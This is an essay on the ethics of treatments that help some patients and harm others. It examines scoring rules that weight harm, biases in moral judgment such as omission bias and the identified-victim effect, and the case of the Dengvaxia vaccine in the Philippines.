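Suppose a hospital changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. Strong antibiotics would be better than no treatment for between half and two-thirds of patients, so the hospital starts giving them. Weak antibiotics would be better than strong ones for between half and two-thirds, so it changes again. But no treatment would be better than weak antibiotics for between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients, so it goes back to giving no treatment.

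Putting extra weight on harm is not a useful solution, because with a weight above 5 the hospital would reject every one of these changes and keep whichever treatment it started with.

Sawant and Stensrud explain that the rule counts how many patients do better, not how much better they do, so escaping death counts the same as avoiding side effects. They would give each outcome a value and choose the treatment with the highest average value, which never produces a circular ranking. The ranking still depends on the values chosen. One plausible set puts strong antibiotics first, weak antibiotics second and no treatment last, and another set reverses that order.

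Koch and colleagues answer that the circle appears only because the hospital compares the treatments in three separate pairs. A doctor choosing among three treatments should score all three at once, using what would happen to the patient under each, which always produces a ranking without circles. They accept that a preference between two treatments may then depend on what the third is like.

A ranking of this kind can still be bad. Suppose patients' outcomes under the three options are independent, and each option's score is the average number of the other two that it would beat for a given patient. Giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89. Giving no treatment therefore ranks first, even though it is the only option under which anyone dies within the year. The score could reflect how much better each outcome is, but a hospital that had worked out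 those values could simply compare each option's average value.

Sawant and Stensrud point out that the circle does not arise when survival and death are the only outcomes and a death caused counts the same as a death prevented, because every benefit is then the same size. Their example therefore doesn't count against an asymmetric rule for the antidotes, but it is a warning to ministries that want to extend such a rule to side effects and partial recoveries.

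### What the rule costs in lives

Sarvet and Stensrud make a simpler objection. They note that an asymmetric rule can be restated as aiming for as few deaths as possible while keeping the number of people harmed and the number not saved below certain limits. Someone who only counts deaths sets no such limits. So when policy-makers use asymmetric rules, "in general, more people will die".

Giving extra weight to deaths caused can lose many lives. Suppose that deaths with the two antidotes are independent and the ministry gives deaths caused a weight of 2. It would refuse any new antidote with which more than 381 of every 4,200 patients die, although 700 die with the old one, so it could give up as many as 318 lives. At a weight of 1.1, it would refuse only if more than 646 died with the new antidote, and could give up at most 53 lives.

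Defenders can reply that the rule exists because the deaths are not all equally bad. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that nobody can observe the difference. A family will almost never learn whether the drug killed a patient who would otherwise have lived, and officials can never check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim. The objection is strong when a drug merely fails to work. It is weaker when a drug poisons people, because a pathologist may be able to find the poison, though that would not show that the patient would have survived on the old drug.

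They also ask why only one treatment should count as "doing" harm. This is easy to answer when the alternative is no treatment. It is harder with two antidotes, because both are injections and the rule depends on which one counts as the change. If a hospital already uses the new antidote, going back to the old one would save 500 people and harm 600, so it should keep the new one at any weight. With a weight of 2, two neighbouring hospitals with identical patients would then be right to keep different antidotes because they had bought different ones in the past. The rule gives no guidance to a newly built hospital, which has no antidote in use.

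Asymmetric scores are easier to defend when treatments have equal survival rates. Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for each unit of expected harm from the ordinary score. In their earlier example, 80% of patients survive with either treatment, but one treatment kills 10% of patients who would have recovered without it. Any penalty puts the other treatment ahead, and no more patients die as a result. A ministry could use a weight of 1.1 only to choose between equally effective drugs and still switch to the new antidote, however many patients it harms.

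### Rules that a trial can settle

Some scoring rules depend on what would have happened otherwise but can be used without knowing how many patients a switch would harm. Koch and colleagues call these rules *additive*, because the score is a sum of terms, one for the patient's outcome under each treatment. An analyst can calculate the average score from survival rates alone. Koch and Imai proved that no other kind of rule allows this for every possible population.

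Sarvet and Stensrud describe a simple test for a choice between two treatments. The scores for a patient whom the switch harms and a patient whom it saves must add up to the same total as the scores for a patient who would live under either treatment and one who would die under either. Christy and Kowalski's rule fails because the first two scores, −1 and 0.5, add up to −0.5, while the other two add up to 0.

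One can make it pass by also subtracting half a point for each patient who would die with either antidote. The switch saves 100 + H patients, harms H, and leaves 600 − H who die either way, so the total is

0.5 × (100 + H) − H − 0.5 × (600 − H) = −250.

The score no longer depends on H, so the ministry can calculate it from the trial. But the new rule no longer singles out the patients whom the switch kills. It gives the same result as subtracting one point for every death with the new antidote and adding half a point for every death with the old one, which is 350 − 600 = −250. Someone who objects to killing patients who would have lived has no obvious reason to give the other deaths with the new antidote double weight as well.

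Likewise, any additive rule for two treatments leads to the same choices as some ordinary rule that considers only the treatment a patient gets and what happens next. With three or more treatments, additive rules can express preferences that ordinary rules cannot. For instance, a doctor could penalize the choice of one drug when another available drug would have cured the patient.

Koch and colleagues conclude that statisticians should work out the best decision under the scoring rule they are given, not tell decision-makers which rule to adopt. In the antidote case, a ministry with a weight of 2 must therefore also tell its statisticians what to assume about H, since at that weight the assumption determines the choice of antidote.

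## Checking the judgment against known biases

A health minister may feel strongly that replacing the old antidote is wrong, and may be right. But psychologists have found that such feelings can depend on details that hardly anyone would offer as a reason, such as a photograph, the order of the options, or which drug the hospital bought first. Their experiments can help the minister work out where the feeling comes from, though some of the best-known results disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

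### One child or five

In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* (2015), Wiss, Andersson and colleagues turned the trolley problem into a choice about a real donation of measles vaccine. They told 581 Swedish students and 651 American adults that a dose would go to one child in Kenya unless the participant chose to deny it to that child and vaccinate five others. Each participant saw names, ages and photographs for the single child, the five others, all six children or none of them.

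Overall, 32.6% left the vaccine with the single child. Identifying that child had very different effects in different experiments.

| | Chose the single child when identified | Chose the single child when not identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Swedish students, first experiment** | 26% | 37% |
| **Swedish students, second experiment** | 21% | 22% |
| **American adults, single child described first** | 52% | 33% |
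| **American adults, five children described first** | 41% | 29% |

The Swedish students felt more sympathy for children with names and faces, but this did not make them more willing to give the single child the vaccine. In the second experiment, students who knew the child's name were also more likely to agree that he should not get "special treatment". Wiss and colleagues suggest that these students resented the pressure to favour him.

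Wiss and colleagues take the 32.6% as a sign that many people follow a strong "do no harm" rule, but other things probably contributed. In the first experiment the single child lived in a remote village, which may have made him seem more vulnerable. When the researchers dropped that detail and stated the default more clearly, the share choosing him fell from 31% to 22%. Among Americans it fell from 43% to 35% when the five children came first in the text. Redirecting a dose that nobody has injected is also not clearly harming someone, since it resembles moving your own safety net from under one person to catch two others. Still, if a third of people will not take a vaccine from one child to save five, a switch that saves six patients for every five it harms will probably meet considerable resistance.

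### Names on a ventilator

Ritov and Garcia (2022), in *Ventilator allocations*, studied a choice that is closer to harming. They asked 1,074 online workers to imagine running a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the only way to give a 35-year-old man a ventilator was to disconnect an 83-year-old man. In the first study, with 255 people, 55.6% would disconnect the older man when neither patient was named, and 42.6% would when both were. In a second study of 350 people, naming the patients lowered the average willingness to disconnect from 4.28 to 3.74 on a seven-point scale.

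The third study, with 469 people, added a version in which both patients arrive together and neither is on the ventilator yet. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for the younger man.

| | Patients without names | Patients with names |
|---|---|---|
| **Older man already on the ventilator** | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| **Both arrive together** | 5.39 | 4.94 |

Names lowered the score by about half a point in both versions, including the one where nobody had to take a ventilator away. The existing arrangement seems to have had about twice the effect, though the two versions used slightly different questions.

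Across the three studies, naming the patients reduced the share of participants who favoured the younger man by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error from 4 to 18. Several of the individual results barely reach or narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the true effect could be small.

Ritov and Garcia call giving the ventilator to the younger man the "efficient" choice and treat the patients' names as an obstacle to it. That assumes doctors should take a ventilator from one patient to save more years of another's life. The names may have distracted people from the years of life at stake, or may have reminded them that the older man had a claim to the treatment he was already receiving. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Ritov and Garcia recommend leaving such decisions to officials who do not know the patients. A ministry choosing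 an antidote is already in that position.

### Whether a face brings in more money

Most of the evidence that people favour identified victims comes from experiments on giving. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to identify a person without revealing anything about them. They gave 76 students $10 each, and half of them then lost it by drawing a card. Each of the others could share their $10 with one of the losers. Students who had already drawn the loser's number gave $3.42 on average, and those who were about to draw it gave $2.12.

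Small and Loewenstein then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate towards a house for a needy family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 if it had yet to choose, although nobody learned which family it was. This distinction is similar to the one Steuwer considers morally important, between hidden victims and victims whom chance will pick. Both results are modest evidence because individual donations varied widely.

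Small, Loewenstein and the psychologist Paul Slovic found a larger effect with a photograph. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), they asked 121 people to donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. On average, people who saw a picture of a little girl gave $2.83, and people who read statistics gave $1.17. When people first read a short lesson about this tendency, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson reduced giving to the girl without noticeably increasing giving in response to the statistics.

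Later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with the girl in 2024 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Kogut and Ritov reported in *The "identified victim" effect* (2005) that a picture brought in much more money for a single child but not for a group of eight. When other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, people offered about $3 of an imaginary $5 whether there was one sick child or eight, and whether or not they saw the children's names and photographs. They offered somewhat less when the children were Russian. An imaginary $5 may be too crude a measure to detect a small effect, but it should have detected one as large as the original.

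A meta-analysis of many experiments found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Researchers who corrected it for journals' tendency to publish positive results put the figure at 0.002. The effect may still occur in some circumstances. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found it when people were in a bad mood but not a good one. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports that identifying a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate, and in one study less willing.

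The most useful result for a ministry probably comes from Erlandsson's *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (2021), which reports ten studies with 9,187 people. Two included a choice between saving one identified patient and saving three unidentified ones. People did not prefer to save fewer lives because the patient had a name. A minister therefore has less reason than the early experiments suggested to fear that a list of names will override everyone's judgment. But someone who thinks identified patients deserve priority cannot support that view by claiming that nearly everyone shares it.

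Some other tendencies that keep people from doing the most good have been replicated. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated four older studies, this time with 1,403 Americans, and again found that people like to divide donations among several projects and favour their own group. A similar wish to give every group something could make a minister reluctant to choose any single antidote.

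### Deaths from the vaccine and deaths from the disease

In a 1990 study of people's reluctance to vaccinate, Ritov and the American psychologist Jonathan Baron described a flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents the flu but sometimes kills. They asked people the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would vaccinate as long as the vaccine killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many people demanded a much safer one. Ritov and Baron attributed this to *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal or greater harm from inaction.

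People became more reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that all the deaths from the vaccine occurred in a particular risk group. The overall risk was the same, and no test could show which children belonged to the group. Telling them about a risk group for the flu made no difference. The snakebite patients include two risk groups, one for each antidote, so a minister with this bias would worry about the gene that makes the new antidote fail and overlook the gene that makes the old one fail.

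Jenni and Loewenstein connect the vaccine result with a more general concern about concentrated risks. They described two programmes, one that would prevent 25 of the 50,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States and one that would prevent all 25 annual deaths at a single motorway interchange. Of 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 44 gave the interchange a higher rating and 13 a lower one. Another 41 people compared the two side by side, and 21 chose the interchange, 3 chose the national programme and 17 said they were equally important. The preference remained when people could see that the numbers were equal, so it is probably not just an oversight.

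Jenni and Loewenstein see little sense in distinguishing a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible 10% of a population from one to which everyone is susceptible and which kills 10% of them. The new antidote and the seven-chamber gun differ in nearly the same way, and Steuwer has an argument for treating them differently. The experiments do not refute that argument, but they show that people may feel the difference only because of how the risk group looks. A minister who relies on the distinction should be able to give the argument.

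Later research has supported omission bias more strongly than the identifiable victim effect. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, replicated a classic experiment on how people judge the morality of harmful actions and omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.77. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections. It was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. A minister's fear of blame for the 500 deaths may therefore be a poor predictor even of what the minister would choose if nobody were going to assign blame.

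### Airbags that kill and risks that people control

The reluctance to accept a poisonous antidote may also come from what Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff called *betrayal aversion* in 2003. They asked people to choose between safety devices, including airbags, smoke alarms and vaccines. One device in each pair was safer overall but had a 0.01% risk of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Most people chose the less safe device. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced this risk with an equal one that did not come from the device, most people chose the safer one.

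Suppose drivers in serious crashes have a 2% chance of dying with airbag A. With airbag B, they have a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself kills them. Of every 10,000 such drivers, 200 die with A and 101 with B. Drivers who prefer A accept 99 extra deaths to avoid one death by airbag. A constraint against harming some people to save others cannot justify this preference, because each driver is choosing only for himself. Drivers may care how they die, but it is hard to see why they should care enough to nearly double their risk of death.

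This makes betrayal aversion a plausible bias in the driver's case, and a minister should consider whether the same feeling explains an objection to the poisonous antidote. The objection may still be right, because the minister is choosing for thousands of people whose interests conflict. If patients who feel betrayed refuse other medicines, as some feared after the Philippine reaction to Dengvaxia, the ministry also has to count the resulting deaths, even if it does not share the feeling.

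People also seem to demand much more safety when someone else controls the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of various activities and estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose, such as generating electricity. Skiing and power stations differ in many other ways, so his figure does not measure the value of control alone. In studies of more than 4,500 people that Azim Shariff and colleagues published in 2021, many would accept a driverless car only if it were far safer than an average driver. One reason was that people believed they drove better than average, but most of them cannot be better than the typical driver. A farmer who is sure that he would always reach hospital within an hour may be making the same mistake. The ministry can check his belief against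 records of when patients arrive.

### What an explanation can show

In 2005 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that scientific explanations can discredit some moral intuitions. Brain scans had suggested that the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge provokes a stronger emotional reaction than the thought of throwing a lever. Singer proposed that humans evolved this reaction because violence in early societies was always at close range. He concluded that we should not trust the intuition that pushing is worse, since it makes no moral difference whether we kill by a method our ancestors could have used.

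The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the scans contribute little to this argument, which depends on the claim that the method of killing is morally irrelevant, and that this claim is itself a moral judgment. Similarly, Ritov and Baron's experiments can show that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, but whether this is a bias depends on whether Foot, Quinn and Woollard are right that the difference matters morally. The case for calling it a bias is strongest when a parent chooses for one child, because the same child bears both risks and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else.

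The intuition in favor of switching may also have a psychological cause. A minister may want to switch because a lower death toll is appealing, or because a briefing paper describes the switch as saving 600 people and not as killing 500. If having a psychological cause were enough to discredit a judgment, it would discredit the judgments both for and against switching.

An intuition is less trustworthy if it changes when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a minister approves the switch after reading that it saves 600 people and rejects it after reading that it kills 500, although both briefings contain the same facts. At least one of these reactions is mistaken, and unless the minister has some other reason to trust one of them, neither is strong evidence for or against the switch.

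How often a known bias changes a judgment depends on the size of its effect. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether moral judgments change when researchers describe the same outcome in positive or negative terms. The average shift was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* pooled 50 results on whether people judge others more harshly when something unrelated disgusts them. It found a small effect, which disappeared after a similar correction.

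We can compare these effects by how often a person picked at random from the first group in an experiment gives a higher rating than a person picked at random from the second. If the difference between the groups' conditions has no effect on ratings, this will happen 50% of the time.

| What differs between the groups | All results | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether the victim is identified** | 53% | 50% |
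| **Whether harm comes from acting or not acting** | 62% | Mostly survives |
| **Whether the wording is positive or negative** | 64% | 56% |
| **Whether something unrelated is disgusting** | 53% | 50% |

These figures justify checking a particular judgment, especially about a choice as close as 700 deaths against 600, but not a general distrust of moral judgment, because even the effect of wording leaves most people's views much the same. A ministry cannot do this check by giving each half of a twelve-person committee a different briefing, since it would need more than 600 people to detect a shift of 0.22 reliably. A more practical check is for each member to read both versions and explain any difference in their answers.

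Asking members whether they care about the number of lives is not a good check. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) found that people who consider a charity effective tend to give more to it (a correlation of 0.42). But when experimenters varied how effective a charity appeared, giving hardly changed (a correlation of 0.03).

The minister can also imagine the reverse choice, in which the new antidote is already in use and someone proposes going back to the old one. Switching to the new antidote would harm 500 patients, and going back would harm 600. If each antidote merely fails to work in some patients, and the minister would refuse to change in either direction, the minister is protecting whichever drug the hospital already has rather than objecting to the harm to the 500.

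The answer is more informative if the new antidote poisons people and the old one does not. A minister who objects to killing should want to go back to the old antidote, even though 100 more people would then die. A minister who would rather keep the new antidote once it is in use was not relying on a constraint against killing.

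## A worked case in the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the world's first licensed vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne tropical disease. The vaccine, from the French company Sanofi Pasteur, protected most of the children but left a minority more likely to fall seriously ill. This was a real switch like the snakebite ministry's, except that the children had previously received no dengue vaccine.

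### Why a second infection is often the dangerous one

There are four types of dengue virus, and about three-quarters of infections cause mild symptoms or none. According to the World Health Organization's position paper *Dengue vaccine* (2018), people who catch a second type have a higher risk of severe dengue, in which leaking blood vessels, bleeding or organ failure can kill. Third and fourth infections are nearly always mild or go unnoticed.

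One explanation involves antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes to recognise a virus. Antibodies against the first type can stay in the blood for decades. When a second type arrives, they may stick to it without disabling it. Macrophages, immune cells that normally destroy whatever antibodies have marked, then swallow a working virus that multiplies inside them. Scott Halstead, an American physician who studied dengue in Bangkok in the 1960s, proposed this mechanism, which scientists call antibody-dependent enhancement.

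Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster* describes a study that followed 6,684 children in Nicaragua and persuaded some of the strongest doubters. Children with a middling antibody level, too low to protect them but high enough to help the virus, had a nearly eight times higher risk of the most dangerous forms of the disease. Other researchers put more weight on the type of virus or on a different part of the immune system.

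Dengvaxia contains live, weakened viruses and, whatever the mechanism, seems to act like an infection without the illness. If a child has had dengue once, the vaccine takes the place of the dangerous second infection, so the next natural infection behaves like a third. If a child has never had dengue, the vaccine takes the place of the milder first infection, so the first natural infection behaves like the dangerous second.

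### How many children the vaccine helps and harms

Sanofi Pasteur's trials followed children for about five years. WHO gives these rates of severe dengue among those aged nine and over:

| Severe cases per 1,000 children | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| **Previously infected** | 4.8 | 1 or fewer |
| **Never infected** | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Vaccinated children who had never been infected ran nearly the same risk as unvaccinated children who had been infected before, as one would expect if the vaccine acts like a first infection.

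*Trolleyology and the Dengue Vaccine Dilemma*, by the physician Lisa Rosenbaum (2018), brought the problem to a wide medical audience. According to *El dilema de la vacuna del dengue* (Agud Fernández, 2018), a Spanish summary of that article, vaccinating a million children over nine would prevent 11,000 hospital admissions and 2,500 severe cases, but would cause 1,000 admissions and 500 severe cases.

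WHO's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018) gives slightly different figures and assumes that about 80% of the million children have already had dengue. In the trials, the vaccine prevented about 15 admissions per 1,000 previously infected children and caused nearly 5 per 1,000 never-infected ones. For severe cases, the numbers were about 4 and 2.3.

| Per million children over five years | Prevented among 800,000 previously infected | Caused among 200,000 never infected | Net reduction |
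|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital admissions** | 12,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| **Severe cases** | 3,200 | 460 | 2,800 |

In WHO's paper, 11,000 is the number of admissions prevented after subtracting the 1,000 that the vaccine causes, so subtracting them again would count the same children twice. The figure of 2,500 severe cases matches neither of WHO's numbers, but in both sources the vaccine prevents at least five severe cases for each one it causes. By WHO's figures the ratio is about seven to one, so a ministry would reject the vaccine only if it gave a severe case caused more than about seven times the weight of one prevented. With the antidotes, any weight above 1.2 is enough to reject the policy that saves more lives.

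The ratio depends heavily on how many of the children have already had dengue. It falls to about four to one if 70% have had it. At the trials' rates, if fewer than about 36% have had it, the vaccine would cause more severe cases than it prevented.

These are cases of illness, and nobody in the trials died of dengue. WHO estimates that 0.1% to 1% of hospital patients with dengue die. If that rate is the same in both groups, 1,000 extra admissions would lead to 1 to 10 deaths, and 12,000 fewer admissions would prevent 12 to 120.

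The estimates of harm are also uncertain. For never-infected children aged 9 to 16, the estimate of 2.3 extra severe cases per 1,000 has a margin of error from 7 fewer to nearly 11 more. The increase was statistically significant only when the analysis included children as young as two. And 460 is a lower limit on the number harmed, because a trial can't show which children would have had severe dengue with or without the vaccine. Among 200,000 never-infected children, about 800 would have severe dengue with the vaccine and about 340 without it. If those were entirely different children, the vaccine would have harmed 800 and protected 340.

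### The Philippine school programme

The Philippine government agreed in December 2015 to buy three million doses, enough for a million nine-year-olds. Scientific American reports that the vaccine alone cost more than the country's whole 2015 vaccination programme, which covered nine diseases. The health department forecast that vaccinating nine-year-olds for five years could reduce dengue cases by 24.2% (Medical Xpress, 2016).

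Two epidemiologists in Manila, Antonio and Leonila Dans, had read in an interim report on the trials that vaccinated Asian children aged two to five were seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be hospitalized with serious dengue in the third year. In March 2016 the Danses and other doctors warned the health secretary in a letter that the vaccine could be risky for some children.

WHO's expert advisers on vaccines knew of this possibility too. *Deliberations of the SAGE working group* (Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues) explains why the advisers nevertheless supported the vaccine in April 2016 for children aged nine and over in places where about 70% or more had already had dengue. Sanofi Pasteur had taken blood before vaccination from only a small share of the children in its trials. Among never-infected children aged 9 to 16 in that sample, 1.8% of the vaccinated were hospitalized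 with dengue, compared with 2.0% of the unvaccinated. The advisers therefore regarded harm to older children as a theoretical risk and asked for more research.

Nothing in that small sample contradicted them, but the age limit was falsely reassuring. Nine-year-olds did better than toddlers partly because more of them had already had dengue, so their good average was weak evidence about the minority who had not. The Manila doctors had no better data than WHO, but they suspected on biological grounds that the average hid a difference between these two groups.

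On 29 November 2017 Sanofi Pasteur announced that a new laboratory test on stored blood samples had separated those groups and shown the extra risk. Connecticut Public (2017) reported within a week that the Philippines had suspended its campaign and Brazil had tightened its rules. By then about 830,000 Filipino children had received at least one dose, and about 370,000 all three.

Parents were furious. By September 2018 the health department had counted 154 deaths from all causes among the vaccinated children and confirmed dengue as the cause of 19. Thiongane (2018) reports in *Forcing Vaccine Progress* that a task force at the Philippine General Hospital judged that three deaths were probably linked to the vaccine, and that public attorneys representing the families disputed its findings. According to Inquirer's *CA rejects Dengvaxia maker's plea to review voiding of FDA license*, the country's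 drug regulator permanently revoked the vaccine's registration that December because Sanofi had not submitted documents showing that the vaccine was safe and effective.

A death from dengue after vaccination does not show that the vaccine caused it. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, applied the trial results to the Philippine children, assuming that 85% had already had dengue. They estimated that over five years the vaccine would reduce severe cases among these children by about 70%. About half of the remaining severe cases would be in previously infected children whom the vaccine had failed to protect, about a fifth would be in never-infected children who would have fallen ill anyway, and the vaccine would have caused the other 28%. Doctors cannot tell which explanation applies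 to a particular child.

Several members of this team had advised WHO on the vaccine. The team also had to assume that one dose has the same effects as three, although most of the Philippine children had not completed the course. But even if the vaccine caused twice as many severe cases as the team estimated, it would still have prevented about five severe cases for each one it caused.

### Vaccinate, test or stop

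After the announcement, governments had three options. They could vaccinate every child in places where at least 80% of nine-year-olds had had dengue. They could test each child's blood and vaccinate only those with signs of a past infection. Or they could stop using the vaccine.

The table compares these options for a million nine-year-olds, 80% of whom have had dengue. It assumes a laboratory test that, according to WHO, detects 91% of past infections and gives a negative result for 98% of people who have never been infected. It also assumes that every eligible child gets all the doses.

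| Severe cases over five years | Prevented | Caused | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccinate everyone** | 3,200 | 460 | 2,800 |
| **Test first** | 2,900 | 9 | 2,900 |
| **Stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the test, the million children all look alike, and the vaccine lowers each one's risk of severe dengue from about 4.2 to about 1.4 per 1,000. On an ex ante view, they all have reason to want it. The test picks out nearly all of the 200,000 never-infected children, whom the vaccine would put at greater risk. A nurse can then leave out the children it identifies without any loss to the others. By contrast, a snakebite hospital that must give everyone the same antidote gains little from knowing who its victims would be, because it can protect them only by sacrificing a larger group.

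But the test misses 72,000 children who have had dengue, and about 300 of them develop severe dengue that the vaccine would have prevented. It also wrongly identifies 4,000 never-infected children as previously infected. With a cruder test that misidentified 20% of never-infected children, 40,000 would get the vaccine by mistake, and it would cause about 90 severe cases.

The price of the test is a weak objection to testing. WHO put it at $4 to $10, so testing a million children would cost at most $10 million. Testing would exclude about 268,000 of them from vaccination. The Philippines paid about $65 for each child's three doses, so this would save more than $17 million on vaccine, though staff, transport and laboratory costs would offset some of the saving.

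Delay and missed visits are more serious obstacles. The laboratory test requires a blood sample and then a second visit, and no rapid test was licensed for this purpose in 2018. In the table, testing prevents only slightly more net severe cases than vaccinating everyone, so it loses its advantage if more than about one child in twenty fails to return. If a ministry gave a case caused twice the weight of a case prevented, testing would keep its advantage until about one child in five failed to return. The right choice therefore depends partly on that weight and partly on how many children return, which a ministry can measure in a small pilot.

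Few places qualify for vaccinating everyone. In a preliminary forecast, WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone only where at least 80% had already had dengue would reach 17% of nine-year-olds in the Philippines, 7% in Brazil and none in Thailand. Testing children first would reach 67%, 50% and 57%. Infection rates can vary greatly over a few kilometres, so a ministry would need many local surveys to find the districts that qualify, and these might cost more than testing the children.

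If a ministry stops vaccinating, it causes no cases, but it leaves many previously infected children exposed to the more dangerous second infection. Flasche and colleagues note that the Philippines reported 130,463 suspected dengue cases and 561 deaths in the first seven months of 2019. Many of these people would have been outside the school programme's age group, so the figures show how serious the disease is but don't measure the harm caused by the suspension.

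WHO's advisers preferred testing, and WHO adopted their advice in 2018. One reason was that parents might turn against other vaccines if officials knowingly put some children at risk. Another was that the children who had never been infected were "technically identifiable". Wilder-Smith and colleagues contrast them with the very few babies who get a blocked bowel from a rotavirus vaccine, since nobody can identify those babies beforehand. They suggest that a duty to do no harm might require officials to identify the children whom Dengvaxia would endanger.

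WHO's background paper leaves open whether mass vaccination would be wrong where testing was not feasible. A country with laboratories and regular school attendance has no good reason to skip the test. In a remote district where most children would never return for the result, the choice is between vaccinating everyone and vaccinating hardly anyone. If nearly all the children there have had dengue, vaccinating hardly anyone is difficult to justify.

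### How far the trolley comparison goes

Rosenbaum compared the dilemma to the trolley problem. In Agud Fernández's summary, the utilitarian calculation is simple but the moral one seems untenable. Although the vaccine had prevented many more cases, the Philippine public did not forgive the harm to never-infected children, especially because it was technically possible to find out who had been infected.

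That possibility also breaks the comparison, because the passer-by at the lever cannot take the one person off the side track, while a blood test lets doctors do almost exactly that for a child the vaccine would put at risk. The passer-by can also see who is on each track, whereas in 2016 no parent knew which group their child belonged to. The school programme was more like the case of the suitcases on the footbridge, because as far as anyone knew it improved everyone's chances. Unlike in that case, though, the harm was only a side effect.

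The vaccine is also harder to defend than either antidote because it can leave a recipient worse off than no treatment would. Snakebite patients will die without treatment, so even a poisonous antidote leaves its victims little worse off. A never-infected child is healthy, and the vaccine more than doubles that child's risk of severe dengue. Omission bias may explain some of the parents' anger, but not all of it, because parents who cared only about their never-infected child's health would be right to refuse the vaccine.

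WHO's modellers partly defended the vaccine. Where nearly everyone eventually catches dengue twice, a never-infected child will probably face the dangerous second infection anyway, and the vaccine only brings that danger forward. They predicted that where 80% of nine-year-olds have had dengue, even never-infected children would benefit on balance within ten years. The trials were too short to test this prediction. The background paper also notes that a child who dies in the early, riskier years never gets the later benefit.

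The paper also notes that people can sue over a medical product that harms them, but that liability is less obvious when they never get the product. This may explain why officials prefer to stop vaccination, but it does not justify that preference. The editorial *Dengue vaccines* (2020) warns that banning Dengvaxia in the name of "do no harm" would result in thousands of preventable cases. That is a good argument against stopping vaccination, but not against testing people before they are vaccinated.

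*Ethics of a partially effective dengue vaccine* (Halstead, Katzelnick and colleagues, 2020), whose authors include both Manila epidemiologists, focuses more on what the country still owed the children. They estimated that the vaccine was 69% effective over four years, but that more than a thousand of the vaccinated children would still be hospitalised with severe dengue. They called for a programme to monitor these children and improve their care. For future use, they wanted an accurate and affordable test and, until one existed, vaccination only for people who signed informed consent.

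Consent would have given Filipino parents a choice that a school campaign may not have made clear to them. But it is a poor substitute for a test, because a parent who accepts the average odds still lacks the most important fact, the child's own odds, which a $10 test could show. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted by the Californian public broadcaster KQED, argues that the ethical bar should be higher for children because they cannot consent for themselves.

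### When a safer alternative exists

In practice, the test-first policy reached very few people. *Dengue Vaccines Harder to Find in 2024* (2024), from the trade website Precision Vaccinations, reports that in Puerto Rico only 145 people had received the vaccine under the policy and 32 had completed the course. Sanofi announced in 2024 that it would discontinue Dengvaxia for lack of demand, according to *Dengue Vaccines*, a page from the CDC, the American public health agency. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists the vaccine's EU authorisation as withdrawn on 21 October 2025.

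By then, more than 40 countries had authorised a second vaccine, Qdenga, from the Japanese company Takeda. In a trial of people aged 4 to 16, it prevented 81% of dengue cases and 95% of hospital admissions. Takeda designed the trial to show how the vaccine performed in people who had never had dengue. The main trial of a third vaccine, from Brazil's Butantan Institute, finished in June 2025, and the EU Clinical Trials Register posted the results that December in *Double-Blind, Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Phase III Clinical Trial to Evaluate Efficacy and Safety* (2025).

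A ministry considering either vaccine should still ask for separate results for people never infected with dengue, covering each of the four virus types over several years. White, Hein and colleagues argue in *Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children* that a dengue vaccine should produce balanced immunity to all four types, to reduce the danger of making the disease worse. High average efficacy could hide a gap in that protection, as it did with Dengvaxia.

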